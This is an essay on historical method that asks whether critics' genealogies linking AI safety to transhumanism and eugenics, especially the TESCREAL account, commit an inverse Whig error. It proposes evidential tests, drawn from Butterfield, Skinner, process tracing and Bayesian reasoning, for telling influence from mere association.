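# Hostile genealogies of AI safety: do they repeat the Whig historian's error in reverse?

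## Whig history and its hostile counterpart

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if humans lost control of them. Some of its critics have written histories in which it descends from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In these histories, transhumanism in turn descends from eugenics, the programme of improving human heredity. Many early eugenicists wanted the state to coerce people, while what philosophers call liberal eugenics leaves the choice to parents.

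The best known of these histories comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, whose acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements. The T stands for transhumanism, and the E for extropianism, the libertarian transhumanist movement that formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and, later, an email list. Singularitarians expect a "singularity", a point at which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans) changes the world faster than anyone can foresee, and they want to help steer it. Modern cosmism, which shares its name with an older Russian philosophy, is the hope that people will merge with their machines and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the LessWrong forum, whose members care about reasoning better and about risk from AI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning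 to find out how to do the most good. Longtermism, which developed largely among them, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

This ancestry may please readers who already dislike AI safety and insult those who work in the field, but neither reaction bears on whether the history is any good. Historians call history that flatters the present "Whig history", and they have spent most of a century working out what is wrong with it. Much of their criticism applies equally to history that discredits the present.

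### Butterfield's complaint

The Whigs were the English party that, from the late seventeenth century, sought to strengthen Parliament against the crown. Historians who sympathised with them described English history as the growth of liberty, which Protestants and Whigs advanced and Catholics and Tories obstructed. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield attacked this approach in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), and people have since applied his label to a much wider range of histories than he had in mind.

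Butterfield argued that a historian who covers four centuries needs some rule for leaving things out, and that the Whig historian's rule is to keep whatever bears on the present. This rule quickly divides people in the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. The historian can then draw a line through the helpers, say from Martin Luther through a long succession of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield called this line a "mental trick". The historian forgets having drawn it and comes to mistake it for a line of causation.

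The method also tends to confirm itself. A historian who looks to Luther for a forerunner of modern freedom can find a hundred modern-sounding quotations, and every one may be accurate, but the historian leaves out whatever doesn't fit the story. Nobody knows where Luther would have ended up if his movement had not suited the ambitions of princes. And the modern world may have resulted from a clash between Protestants and Catholics whose outcome both sides would have hated.

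Asking how something arose can lead a historian to assign either praise or blame. Butterfield noticed that "How did religious liberty arise?" easily becomes a question about whom to thank for it. Someone who studies the sixteenth century closely is more likely to ask why people then were so given to persecution, and Butterfield doubted that anyone was competent to explain the origins of religious liberty before answering that question.

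Butterfield thought specialists seldom made the Whig historian's mistake while researching their own subject, because they became absorbed in details such as Marie Antoinette's earrings. They were more likely to make it when they stepped back to write a survey. This matters for the critics' histories of AI safety, because a single article or chapter that runs from early eugenics to a present-day research field has to abridge heavily.

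Butterfield also made the stronger claim that the web of causes is so tangled that no historian can take a single feature of twentieth-century life and name the sixteenth-century event that caused it. This seems to prove too much, because if it held generally, nobody could ever establish a long lineage, friendly or hostile. But he allowed that a historian can trace, "with some probability", the sequence of events from one generation to the next. By that standard, anyone who proposes a long line of descent should build it out of short steps and have evidence for each.

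### Skinner on meanings that arrive later

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a related complaint about historians of ideas. One of his examples in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius had therefore founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a lesson about the fall of the Roman Republic that writers began to draw about two centuries after his death. Marsilius was adapting Aristotle and was not writing about political freedom. He could not have contributed, well or badly, to the debate over separating powers, because its terms did not yet exist.

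Skinner called one version of this mistake the "mythology of prolepsis". Prolepsis means speaking of something later as though it already existed. A historian makes this mistake by confusing an episode's significance in retrospect with what it meant to the people in it. For example, later writers have treated Petrarch's climb of Mont Ventoux in 1336 as the opening of the Renaissance. The climb may have that significance, but Petrarch cannot have intended it.

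Some of the histories Skinner criticized were hostile, such as those that portrayed Plato as a totalitarian politician or held Rousseau responsible for totalitarianism. Rousseau's books could have helped later dictators whatever he intended. But saying that he "was laying the ground for dictatorship" is a claim about what he was doing, and he could not have been doing that under any description he would have understood. A writer who has evidence only for the effects can start making claims about intentions without noticing, and readers often do the same.

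A hostile historian who asks whom to blame for the present can reason in the same way as a Whig historian who asks whom to thank. Each sorts past figures by their relation to the present, connects the chosen ones in a line of descent, and mistakes that line for a cause. This report calls the hostile version the inverse Whig error. A writer commits it by choosing discreditable ancestors because of a judgement about the present, and by reading present motives into them.

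### Why a purpose is not enough to convict

The critics of AI safety obviously wrote with a purpose, but that alone does not show that they repeat the Whig historian's error. In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science* (2020), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues that presentism, meaning history written from the standpoint of present concerns, is unavoidable. A historian who thought exactly like Aristotle would be unable to explain Aristotle to anyone else, and other historians would have to decipher what that historian wrote. Butterfield accepted that all general history abridges, and abridging requires some view of what matters.

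For Chang, whiggism is only one kind of presentism, the kind that assumes the present is plainly better than the past. Even this kind has its uses. A plaque on a chapel in Leeds calls Joseph Priestley, its minister from 1767 to 1773, the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley thought he had discovered "dephlogisticated air", so the plaque is anachronistic, but it helps correct the view that his rival Antoine Lavoisier deserves all the credit.

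Chang is more enthusiastic about what he calls "emancipatory" history, which weakens the influence of a present arrangement by showing that it resulted from choices that could have gone differently. A critic who thinks AI safety has too much influence could fairly claim to be writing this kind of history. But Chang thinks it is limited because it is always a reaction to a legacy that people already find undesirable.

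Michael Gordin, another historian of science, is much stricter. In *The Tory Interpretation of History* (2014), a review of an earlier book by Chang, he defends the effort to take the past on its own terms, even though historians never fully succeed, because it teaches people to see the world from someone else's point of view. His "Tory" history is therefore not the inverse Whig error, since he isn't asking for partisan history from the other side. Yet even Gordin clears Chang of Butterfield's original charge, partly because Chang is aware of his own assumptions and open about them. Butterfield had written that assumptions are harmless as long as historians know they are assumptions, but do damage when historians unknowingly organise the facts around them and then present the result as a lesson of history.

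*In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage 2022) distinguishes five meanings that historians give to "presentism". Only one is Butterfield's target, teleology, in which the past matters only as the origin of the present. Choosing a subject because it matters now is a different practice. Armitage's example is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who has written about the tobacco industry and climate change denial. *Merchants of Doubt*, her book with Erik Conway, is very hostile to its subjects, but it also uses documents to trace named scientists from one campaign to the next. A critic would have to challenge those documents to refute the book, because Oreskes and Conway's disapproval of the tobacco industry does not show that their account is wrong.

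### Genealogy as a genre

Hostile genealogy, which traces an idea's origins in order to discredit it, has a respectable history. Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) that the Christian contrast of good and evil grew out of the resentment of the weak against the strong, and he wanted his readers to trust it less once they knew this. Whether its origin alone is reason to trust it less is a separate question. Nietzsche also warned against reading the present purpose of punishment back into its beginnings, since people keep taking over old practices and putting them to new uses.

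In *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (1977), the French philosopher Michel Foucault built a method out of Nietzsche's remarks about origins. He started with the German words Nietzsche used for origin. One of them, *Ursprung*, can suggest a special first moment that already contains a thing's true nature. Nietzsche often mocked that idea. He proposed a shameful origin (*pudenda origo*) for morality instead of the noble foundation philosophers looked for, and he described religion as an invention, a kind of conjuring trick.

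Foucault preferred to study what Nietzsche called *Herkunft* (descent) and *Entstehung* (emergence), which is nearly the opposite of looking for the shameful origin of whatever one dislikes. A historian who traces descent finds many small events and accidents behind something that had looked like a single thing. To explain its emergence, the historian describes a struggle between forces that led to a result none of them had been heading for. Foucault and Butterfield agree that history does not run in a straight line.

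This restricts anyone who cites Foucault to justify a history of AI safety. A genealogist of his kind would look for many unrelated sources and would expect the field to look less unified at the end of the inquiry than at the beginning. A writer who instead traces a single line from a founding sin that still shapes the movement today has kept the *Ursprung* and only changed it from noble to shameful.

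### Four faults that a reader can check

Once purpose and hostility are excluded, four faults remain, and a reader can check for each. Suppose a town has a campaign for free swimming lessons in schools, the campaign takes money from a firm that builds pools, and a local columnist who cannot stand the campaign decides to write its history.

The columnist finds a dozen people who pressed for swimming lessons before 1900, including several doctors, two headmistresses, a lifeboatman's widow, and an admiral who wanted stronger crews for colonial wars. The column is about the admiral, while the campaign's own website features the widow. Every sentence in the column may be true, but the columnist is wrong to select an ancestor for his bad reputation. A reader can detect this error by writing down the rule that makes the admiral an ancestor and checking who else satisfies it but was left out. The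 admiral's bad reputation may also be recent. If the town once put up a statue to him, then choosing him for that reputation means choosing by present standards, which is what Butterfield objected to.

One of the headmistresses wrote to the school board in 1888 to ask for a rope and a plank at the river. With the pool firm in mind, the columnist calls this an early attempt to create demand for pools. Nobody was selling pools to schools in that town in 1888, so she cannot have meant it that way. The columnist is projecting present motives onto the past, and Skinner's argument easily answers this kind of claim. It would be harder to answer a claim that she looked down on the poor and wanted their children kept busy. Chang points out that historians often explain people's actions convincingly by racist, sexist or imperialist motives that those people would sincerely have denied, so a denial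 from the headmistress would not settle the matter. But the columnist would still need evidence from her own time, such as her other letters, because the pool firm's accounts are not evidence about 1888.

The town had a Humane Swimming Society until 1911. The present campaigners took the same name in 1987 because one of them had seen it on an old enamel sign and liked it. The columnist writes as if a single organisation had carried on for a century. A shared name is usually the easiest link to find, but it doesn't establish continuity because, as Skinner stressed, people can use the same words with quite incompatible intentions. The columnist should look for something that passed from the old society to the new one, such as a member or a pamphlet that somebody actually read.

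Finally, the old society's members voted in 1902, by 41 to 38, against merging with a navy club. The column omits this vote because it presents the contract with the pool firm as the inevitable result of the admiral's programme. A writer who treats an outcome as inevitable has no reason to mention moments when things nearly went another way, so a history that leaves out all of them deserves suspicion. Butterfield thought that perhaps the greatest lesson of history was how unpredictable the consequences of any decision are, and that people could learn it only from the detail.

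A history can have one of these faults without the others. A bad argument for an ancestry also does not show that the ancestry is false. The admiral's old flag lieutenant may have trained the woman who started the 1987 campaign, in the clubs that preceded it. The column does not rule this out, and somebody would have to go through the minutes to find out.

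## The lineage from eugenics to AI safety as its critics tell it

Gebru and Torres gave the fullest version of their history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which they published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They looked beyond AI safety to ask why companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they first argue that engineers can test a system that has a definite job, but nobody can properly test the safety of one with no defined use. They then ask why so many people in AI treat building such a system as an unquestioned goal.

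They answer that the values behind the goal come largely from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists their sources: writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and money, and other scholars' work on eugenics and transhumanism.

### From Galton to the AI companies

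The story begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics". Supporters of what Gebru and Torres call first-wave eugenics encouraged births among people with traits they admired (positive eugenics) and tried to prevent them among people they considered unfit (negative eugenics). According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres place this wave's decline in the 1970s. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, in theory, to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres doubt second-wave eugenicists' claim to have left the old prejudices behind, and the TESCREAL movements are their main example.

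Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians formed an organised movement about thirty years later. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres published in Truthdig in June 2023, traces the rest of the sequence. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel all took part in the early Extropian movement. Goertzel later wrote a manifesto for modern cosmism and helped popularise the term "AGI". Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. In Torres's telling, effective altruism arose when Rationalists turned to ethics. Longtermism followed in the early 2010s, when some effective altruists realised how many people could live in the future. Bostrom estimated that there could be at least 10^58, all of them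 digital.

Investors and founders with ties to these circles then helped start DeepMind and OpenAI. As AGI began to seem closer, some people who had looked forward to it began to fear that it would kill everyone and end the future they hoped for. AI safety enters the critics' story at this point. Torres wrote that longtermists "pioneered" the field because a safe AGI would make it much more likely that all those future people would exist.

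In the 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres separately argued that the language of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they build unsafe products and avoid answering for the harm. This charge is about how companies use the word "safety", so it could be true of a company that had never hired a longtermist. It might not apply to a university researcher, even one whose whole career longtermists had funded.

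### One label for seven movements

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven movements as a bundle. The first is that the movements have common roots and overlapping membership. In the Truthdig article, Torres compared them to suburban sprawl, where one town runs into the next. The second is that they share an eschatology, a set of beliefs about the final fate of humanity, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres add that prominent people who warn of doom still think the possible paradise is worth the risk. Their third reason is that discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are pervasive throughout the community. The fourth is that the movements have enormous influence, because current and former billionaires such as Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

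Influence is an odd reason to believe the bundle exists. It explains why the bundle would matter if there is one, but it doesn't show that there is one, since a billionaire can fund an opera house and a kidney ward without making them a single institution.

The authors don't apply the label to everyone who wants to build AGI. They accept that some of these people don't hold the views, and that people who work on AGI may not realize how close they are to those who do. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race, which could be true even if the engineers in a laboratory had never heard of Extropianism.

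The movement's membership is harder to define. In one 2023 article, Torres defined a "TESCREAList" both as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. By 2026 Torres instead required the belief that people ought to create a new posthuman species. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, calls herself an effective altruist, and reads LessWrong is a TESCREAList on the looser 2023 definition but not on the stricter one. She isn't one on the 2026 definition either, unless she also believes people should create posthumans, and Torres now says that some effective altruists fall outside the movement. Estimates of the movement's size and wealth will therefore differ greatly depending on the definition.

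Some writers accept the vagueness. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, an essay on AI companies' warnings of extinction, borrows another scholar's description of the bundle as a "fuzzy logic set" with fluid borders. A fuzzy set can be real, as the set of tall people is, but the fuzzier it is, the less we can infer about other members' opinions from those of one member.

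### Four claims that need different evidence

This account contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another, but people tend to accept or reject the account as a whole.

1. The seven movements form one cluster.
2. The cluster descends from eugenics.
3. Eugenic attitudes persist in the cluster.
4. The cluster explains both the race to build AGI and the field of AI safety.

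Claim 1 concerns recent events and people who are mostly still alive, so emails, membership records and surveys can test it. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label is informative at all. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), Brennan gave the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres includes under the label. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan considers that an important disagreement.

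Torres regards such divisions in Silicon Valley as family disputes, which can be vicious even though the family shares most other things. Brennan acknowledges some overlap, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. Effective accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, and their movement began partly as a mockery of effective altruism. Torres includes even them in the cluster because, on Torres's view, they too want to colonise space and build a vast civilisation there. This may be right, but if sworn opponents can belong to one cluster, the critics need to say what sort of disagreement would put someone outside it. Otherwise they risk mistaking a shared name, which they supplied themselves, for continuity.

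For claim 2, the critics need the short, documented steps that Butterfield asked for. Their widest gap is between Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and the Extropians of the late 1980s. The critics may have picked Huxley for his bad reputation, and they may be reading later aims into his work. Torres listed him among the "early transhumanists", which is harmless if it means that he used the word and held a version of the view. But Huxley died in 1975, before the organised movement existed, and a reader who takes the phrase to mean that he was working towards what the Extropians wanted makes the mistake Skinner called prolepsis.

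Torres also connects transhumanism to eugenics by definition. If letting people choose to enhance themselves or their children counts as liberal eugenics, then transhumanism is a form of eugenics, whether or not Huxley influenced any transhumanist. Philosophers can dispute whether that classification is sensible, but it doesn't support claim 2, which is about descent.

Gebru and Torres tie claim 3 closely to claim 2. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, made for the paper, they write that the goal of AGI has eugenic roots and that "as a result" racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build it. In the Truthdig article, Torres cites an old email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. According to Torres, Bostrom later apologised for using a racial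 slur but did not withdraw the claim. Torres adds that Bostrom had listed, among possible threats to humanity's future, the prospect that less intellectually talented people would have more children. Torres also cites a former effective altruist, who reported in *Vox* that effective altruism's leaders had tested a score card for members that took off points for an IQ below 120.

These examples are evidence that some influential people held such attitudes or acted on them, but they do not show how common the attitudes are. To justify the words "as a result", the critics would also have to show that the attitudes came through the lineage and not from the surrounding society, where many people hold similar views without having been influenced by Huxley. Shared vocabulary, such as talk of IQ, can make one group look like a continuation of another that never influenced it.

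Claim 4 is the most ambitious. Torres wrote in 2023 that little of what was happening in AI made sense outside the TESCREAL framework. Torres grants in the same article that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies "no less integral" to the AI race. *TESCREAL*, Torres's entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, goes further and describes the race as having emerged to fulfil "the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". This risks treating the outcome as inevitable. A historian would want to know whether someone would have built the same systems for money if the Extropians had never met, and when the companies could have taken another course. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the account ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

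The part of claim 4 about AI safety needs its own evidence. Even if the critics could prove that a wish for utopia launched every AGI company, that would not show that the same wish produced the safety field, because people can come to fear a technology for reasons unrelated to why others wanted it.

### How the account changed between 2023 and 2026

By July 2025 Torres was writing more about what transhumanists want than about where they came from. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) contrasts twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted certain human groups to dominate the others, with transhumanists, who want to create a new species. Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to leave biology behind altogether, either by uploading human minds to computers or by building AI systems that replace humanity.

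The evidence in this article is recent. When a *New York Times* columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, for example, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He also said that he would rather keep his body, so Torres doesn't count him as a digital eugenicist. A clearer case is a 2025 symposium in a San Francisco mansion titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Someone alarmed by this would have the same reason for alarm if Galton had never lived. The article therefore adds very little to claim 2, although it may help with claim 1 by showing what some of these people now have in common.

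The encyclopedia entry, which Religion News Service described as forthcoming in May 2026, adds a second ancestor, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose thinkers hoped to raise the dead and settle space. Torres dates the TESCREAL movement to the early 1990s but traces its roots to both Cosmism and twentieth-century eugenics. The Cosmists have a much better reputation than the eugenicists, so including them is slight evidence against the suspicion that Torres chooses ancestors only to discredit their descendants. However, the subtitle of the 2024 paper mentions only eugenics.

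In 2026 Torres called TESCREAL "a term of intellectual history" and traced all the other movements in the acronym back to Extropianism, describing each as an offshoot of it or something it made possible. Torres also suggested that a deeper history would go back to the "Californian ideology", the mixture of counterculture and free-market thinking that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described in 1995. It would then go further back to capitalism and Baconianism, the hope that science will give people command over nature. Torres had published nothing on these older roots and proposed them as a good subject for a doctoral dissertation.

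This longer and more mixed list of ancestors is closer to what Foucault meant by descent. But capitalism and Francis Bacon helped shape most of modern industry, so they can't explain what is distinctive about the people who build AGI or those who fear it. Torres now looks more to shared beliefs for that explanation, claiming that both groups want a posthuman future and that people in AI safety only want to solve the problem of control first.

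Torres also acknowledged that people who hear the label as a term of abuse are not entirely wrong, since Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. That doesn't disqualify it as a historical term, since "Whig" and "Tory" both began as insults.

### Other hostile histories

The science writer Adam Becker places an "ideology of technological salvation" at the core of how many venture capitalists and technology executives see the world. He chose the phrase before he came across Gebru and Torres's work, so where he agrees with them about claim 1, he gives that claim some independent support. He doesn't help with claim 2, because describing what people believe doesn't show where they got the belief. "Salvation" may also cover several quite different hopes, so a historian who relied on the word could again mistake shared words for continuity.

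Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and the author of *Tech Agnostic*, told Religion News Service that this worldview is a religion, and a more influential one than most of the world's religions. Torres similarly compares the singularity to the Rapture, an AI apocalypse to the last judgement, and freezing the dead to a kind of resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". That is good evidence about one person's experience, but resemblance is an awkward way to identify AI safety's ancestors, because if it were enough, Christianity would have at least as strong a claim as eugenics.

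Other writers trace a link to eugenics without going through transhumanism. Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025), as Data & Society describes it, draws a direct line from the data and prediction techniques of past eugenicists to today's "big data" companies. Cockerell's *'A hotbed of eugenics'* (2026) makes the link through Stanford University, a former centre of scientific racism whose history Silicon Valley is supposedly reviving with attempts to breed "super babies". Critics may have reached eugenics by three routes because it really is an ancestor, or because each writer already knew to look for it. A reader could check by asking what else in the history of Stanford or of statistics would count as an ancestor by the same rule.

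The account also changes as others repeat it. Wallens describes Extropianism as the view that human cloning is the best way to improve humanity, whereas Torres, in the Truthdig article, had listed its values as perpetual progress, self-transformation, rational thinking and intelligent technology.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, makes a larger change to Gebru and Torres's argument. They were mainly trying to explain the race to build AGI, but Silva cites them as having traced much of the AI safety movement's own lineage to first-wave eugenics. Silva then infers that it is "not an accident" that the field leaves anti-Black racism outside its scope. That inference risks treating the field's present shape as the inevitable result of its origins.

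Silva did later collect evidence, and stated beforehand which results would count against the paper's expectations. The study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it central, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

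Some of this follows from the way Silva set up the categories. Each paper could belong to only one, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would tend to count as ethics even if its authors thought of it as safety work. More telling, only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers in the whole collection described racial harm in safety terms. That result would be expected if the safety field had inherited the eugenicists' contempt for Black people, but also if safety researchers had left discrimination to colleagues who were already studying it. Silva assumed the ancestry and measured only what the papers were about, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

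## How to tell influence from association

Choosing between the two explanations of Silva's figures requires finding out where the safety field got its outlook. Historians of ideas face the same task when they claim that an earlier writer shaped a later one. Influence is causal, meaning that the later person would have thought or acted differently without the earlier source. Association requires only shared members, venues, funders, words or themes, so it is much easier to find.

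Even a close association between two people doesn't show that either influenced the other. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine were close friends with parallel careers, and both called themselves behaviourists. Yet scholars knew little about how either had influenced the other, so Verhaegh took up the question in *The Behaviorisms of Skinner and Quine*.

### Skinner's conditions and Oakley's reply

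Quentin Skinner, the historian who warned against prolepsis, considered most explanations by influence to be mythology, although he thought the concept could still explain something. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l’influence en histoire des idées*, sets out the three conditions that Skinner required before anyone could say that an earlier writer, A, influenced a later writer, B:

1. The doctrines of A and B are really similar. (In Carvalho's version, historians must also know that B studied A's work.)
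2. B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A.
3. The similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence, meaning that B did not work out the doctrine independently.

Historians often say that Hobbes influenced Locke, but Skinner thought this claim failed the first two conditions. He gave no example that met all three, and he wasn't sure anyone could ever meet the third.

Francis Oakley, a historian of medieval political thought, replied that these tests are paralysing, because no historian of ideas could ever speak of influence if the claim had to pass all three. Fasolt (2001) explains in *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley* that Oakley had a long lineage of his own to defend. It began with the late medieval theory that a general council of the church could overrule a pope. Oakley argued that this theory had a lasting effect on European political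 thought, up to the English revolution of 1688.

Oakley's method of building this lineage answers Skinner better than Oakley's complaint does. He defined the theory so narrowly that even Marsilius of Padua fell outside it. He then looked for the people who had passed it on, such as John Major and Jacques Almain, who carried it into the sixteenth century. From there he followed it through French Protestant writers into seventeenth-century England. These are the short steps that Butterfield asked for. Oakley also gave up part of the story he had inherited from an earlier historian, J. N. Figgis. Figgis believed the theory had secular roots, but Brian Tierney had shown that it came from the church's own law. Fasolt considers the route securely established, though Cary Nederman disputed how closely the medieval theory was related to modern constitutionalism.

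Carvalho agrees that Skinner's conditions usually rule out the word "influence", but gives an example where the word is justified. In 1767 Catherine II of Russia issued the *Nakaz*, her instructions for a new code of laws. At least 245 of its 526 articles came from Montesquieu. She had been reading *The Spirit of the Laws* since 1754, and in 1765 she admitted in a letter to the philosopher d'Alembert that she had "pillaged" Montesquieu without naming him.

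This case exposes a weakness in Skinner's second condition, which concerns where B *could* have found the doctrine. Catherine surely could have found some of Montesquieu's ideas in other books, but the copied passages show where she did find them. It therefore makes more sense to treat all three as conditions that a claim can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Carvalho also points out that Catherine read Montesquieu to reform Russia, which had not been his purpose. So even proof that an idea passed from one person to another would not show that they had the same motives.

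### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Skinner's conditions apply to a whole claim, but a historian usually has to weigh evidence one piece at a time, such as a letter or a friendship. Political scientists do this by process tracing, in which they test a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation would leave. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

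| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | What a pass does to rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes a little more plausible | It becomes a little less plausible | Weakens them slightly |
| Hoop | It stays in contention | It is out | Weakens them somewhat |
| Smoking gun | It has strong confirmation | It becomes somewhat less plausible | Weakens them substantially |
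| Doubly decisive | It has strong confirmation | It is out | Eliminates them |

The friendship between Quine and B. F. Skinner is weak evidence of influence, because friends who agree often held the same views before they met.

Dates make good hoop tests. Marsilius could not have got the separation of powers from the later writers on Rome, because he died long before them. If they had written before him, the claim would have survived, but the dates alone would have been little reason to believe it.

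Catherine's copied articles are smoking-gun evidence that Montesquieu influenced her, because hardly anyone reproduces long stretches of a book by accident. But most people who learn from a book don't copy it out, so if she had copied nothing, that would have been only weak evidence that she owed him nothing.

A doubly decisive test has to confirm one explanation and rule out the others. A single piece of evidence seldom does both, so Collier suggests combining several. Going by the copied articles alone, Catherine could have taken them from another writer who had already copied Montesquieu. But in her letter to d'Alembert she names Montesquieu and calls his book her "breviary", which practically rules that out.

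The same evidence can be a stronger or weaker test depending on what the investigator already knows. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If the knife is extraordinary, it is a "smoking gun" that shows he meant to injure the horse. If it is only a bit odd, it is a "straw in the wind", which is weak evidence. Similarly, two writers' shared use of the word "progress" is almost no evidence of influence, but a strange phrase that both use in the same sense may be strong evidence if nobody else was using it.

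Holmes concludes that the horse killed the trainer with a kick. Most of the evidence against the horse is weak, and he relies mainly on ruling out the two human suspects. This reasoning works only if the list of suspects is complete.

### The rivals to direct influence

When two people hold similar ideas, the later one may have taken them from the earlier one, but there are at least four other explanations.

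Two similar ideas may have a common cause. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. A historian who knew only that their theories were alike might guess that one had taken the idea from the other, but part of the likeness came from Malthus.

Darwin and Wallace are also the standard example of independent invention, since neither got the theory itself from reading Malthus. Darwin had written it out in 1844, fourteen years before Wallace sent him an essay with much the same idea. Independent invention is most likely where many people are working on the same problem with similar tools.

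Sometimes an idea can't be traced to a single book or person because most educated people of the time share it. Carvalho gives the example of a quarrel over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that it came essentially from the bills of rights of the American states, and he set the texts side by side to prove it. Émile Boutmy, a French political scientist, replied by comparing the Declaration with the writings of the French Enlightenment philosophers, above all Rousseau. Both men found real resemblances and treated them as proof of influence. Jellinek also traced the American texts back to the German Reformation, and Boutmy suspected him of wanting a German source for a French achievement. Historians now think the Declaration was a compromise among many strands of thought. A critic who lays a eugenicist's sentence beside a transhumanist's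 is using Jellinek's method, and needs more evidence to show that one led to the other.

The remaining rival explanation is retrospective adoption, in which people name an ancestor after forming their own views, as the swimming campaigners did with the old society's name. It is easy to miss because the later person openly claims the connection. Otto von Bismarck, for example, saw the "guiding principle" of Frederick the Great in his own policies. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, cites a biographer who accepted this, but questions what such a statement can prove. The speaker may want to be linked with a greater or more fashionable name, may have picked up the earlier figure's views from somebody in between, or may be hiding a duller or more dangerous source. Skinner concludes that historians have no procedure for turning testimony about influence into evidence of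 it.

That seems too pessimistic. Some of these motives are much less likely in a private note than in a public speech, and nobody can claim an ancestor for an idea in a letter written before the idea existed. A historian can use a statement's date and audience to help choose between Skinner's explanations, though not with certainty.

Rival explanations can also be true together. Collier originally treated competing explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum to the article he endorsed Sherry Zaks's argument that they often are not. Someone could absorb a general outlook from their surroundings and take a specific argument from one person. Similarly, the critics' claim 2, that the cluster descends from eugenics, could be true of only one idea in it.

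### A worked example

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of updating beliefs in response to evidence. The researcher estimates how probable a finding would be if there had been influence, and how probable it would be if there had been none. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the initial odds of influence by this ratio gives the new odds.

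Suppose a philosopher publishes an idea that resembles one an older writer already held. The older writer may have influenced the philosopher, or they may only have moved in the same circles. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Finding | Probability if there was influence | Probability if there was only a common milieu | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
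| Both were on the same mailing list | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| They were not on the same list | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| The philosopher privately acknowledged the debt before the idea appeared | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
| No such acknowledgement turns up | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |

Shared membership of the list is very likely if there was influence, but it is also quite likely if there wasn't, because people in a small milieu tend to join the same lists. Finding it raises a 50% probability of influence only to 56%. Finding that they had not shared the list would change the probability more, so membership is a loose hoop test.

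The private acknowledgement is much rarer. Few people write such things down and fewer still keep them, so the probability of finding one is only 0.3 even if the influence was real. But without any influence the probability is just 0.02, so finding one multiplies the odds of influence by 15. The acknowledgement is therefore a smoking gun, since finding one is strong evidence of influence, while not finding one lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%.

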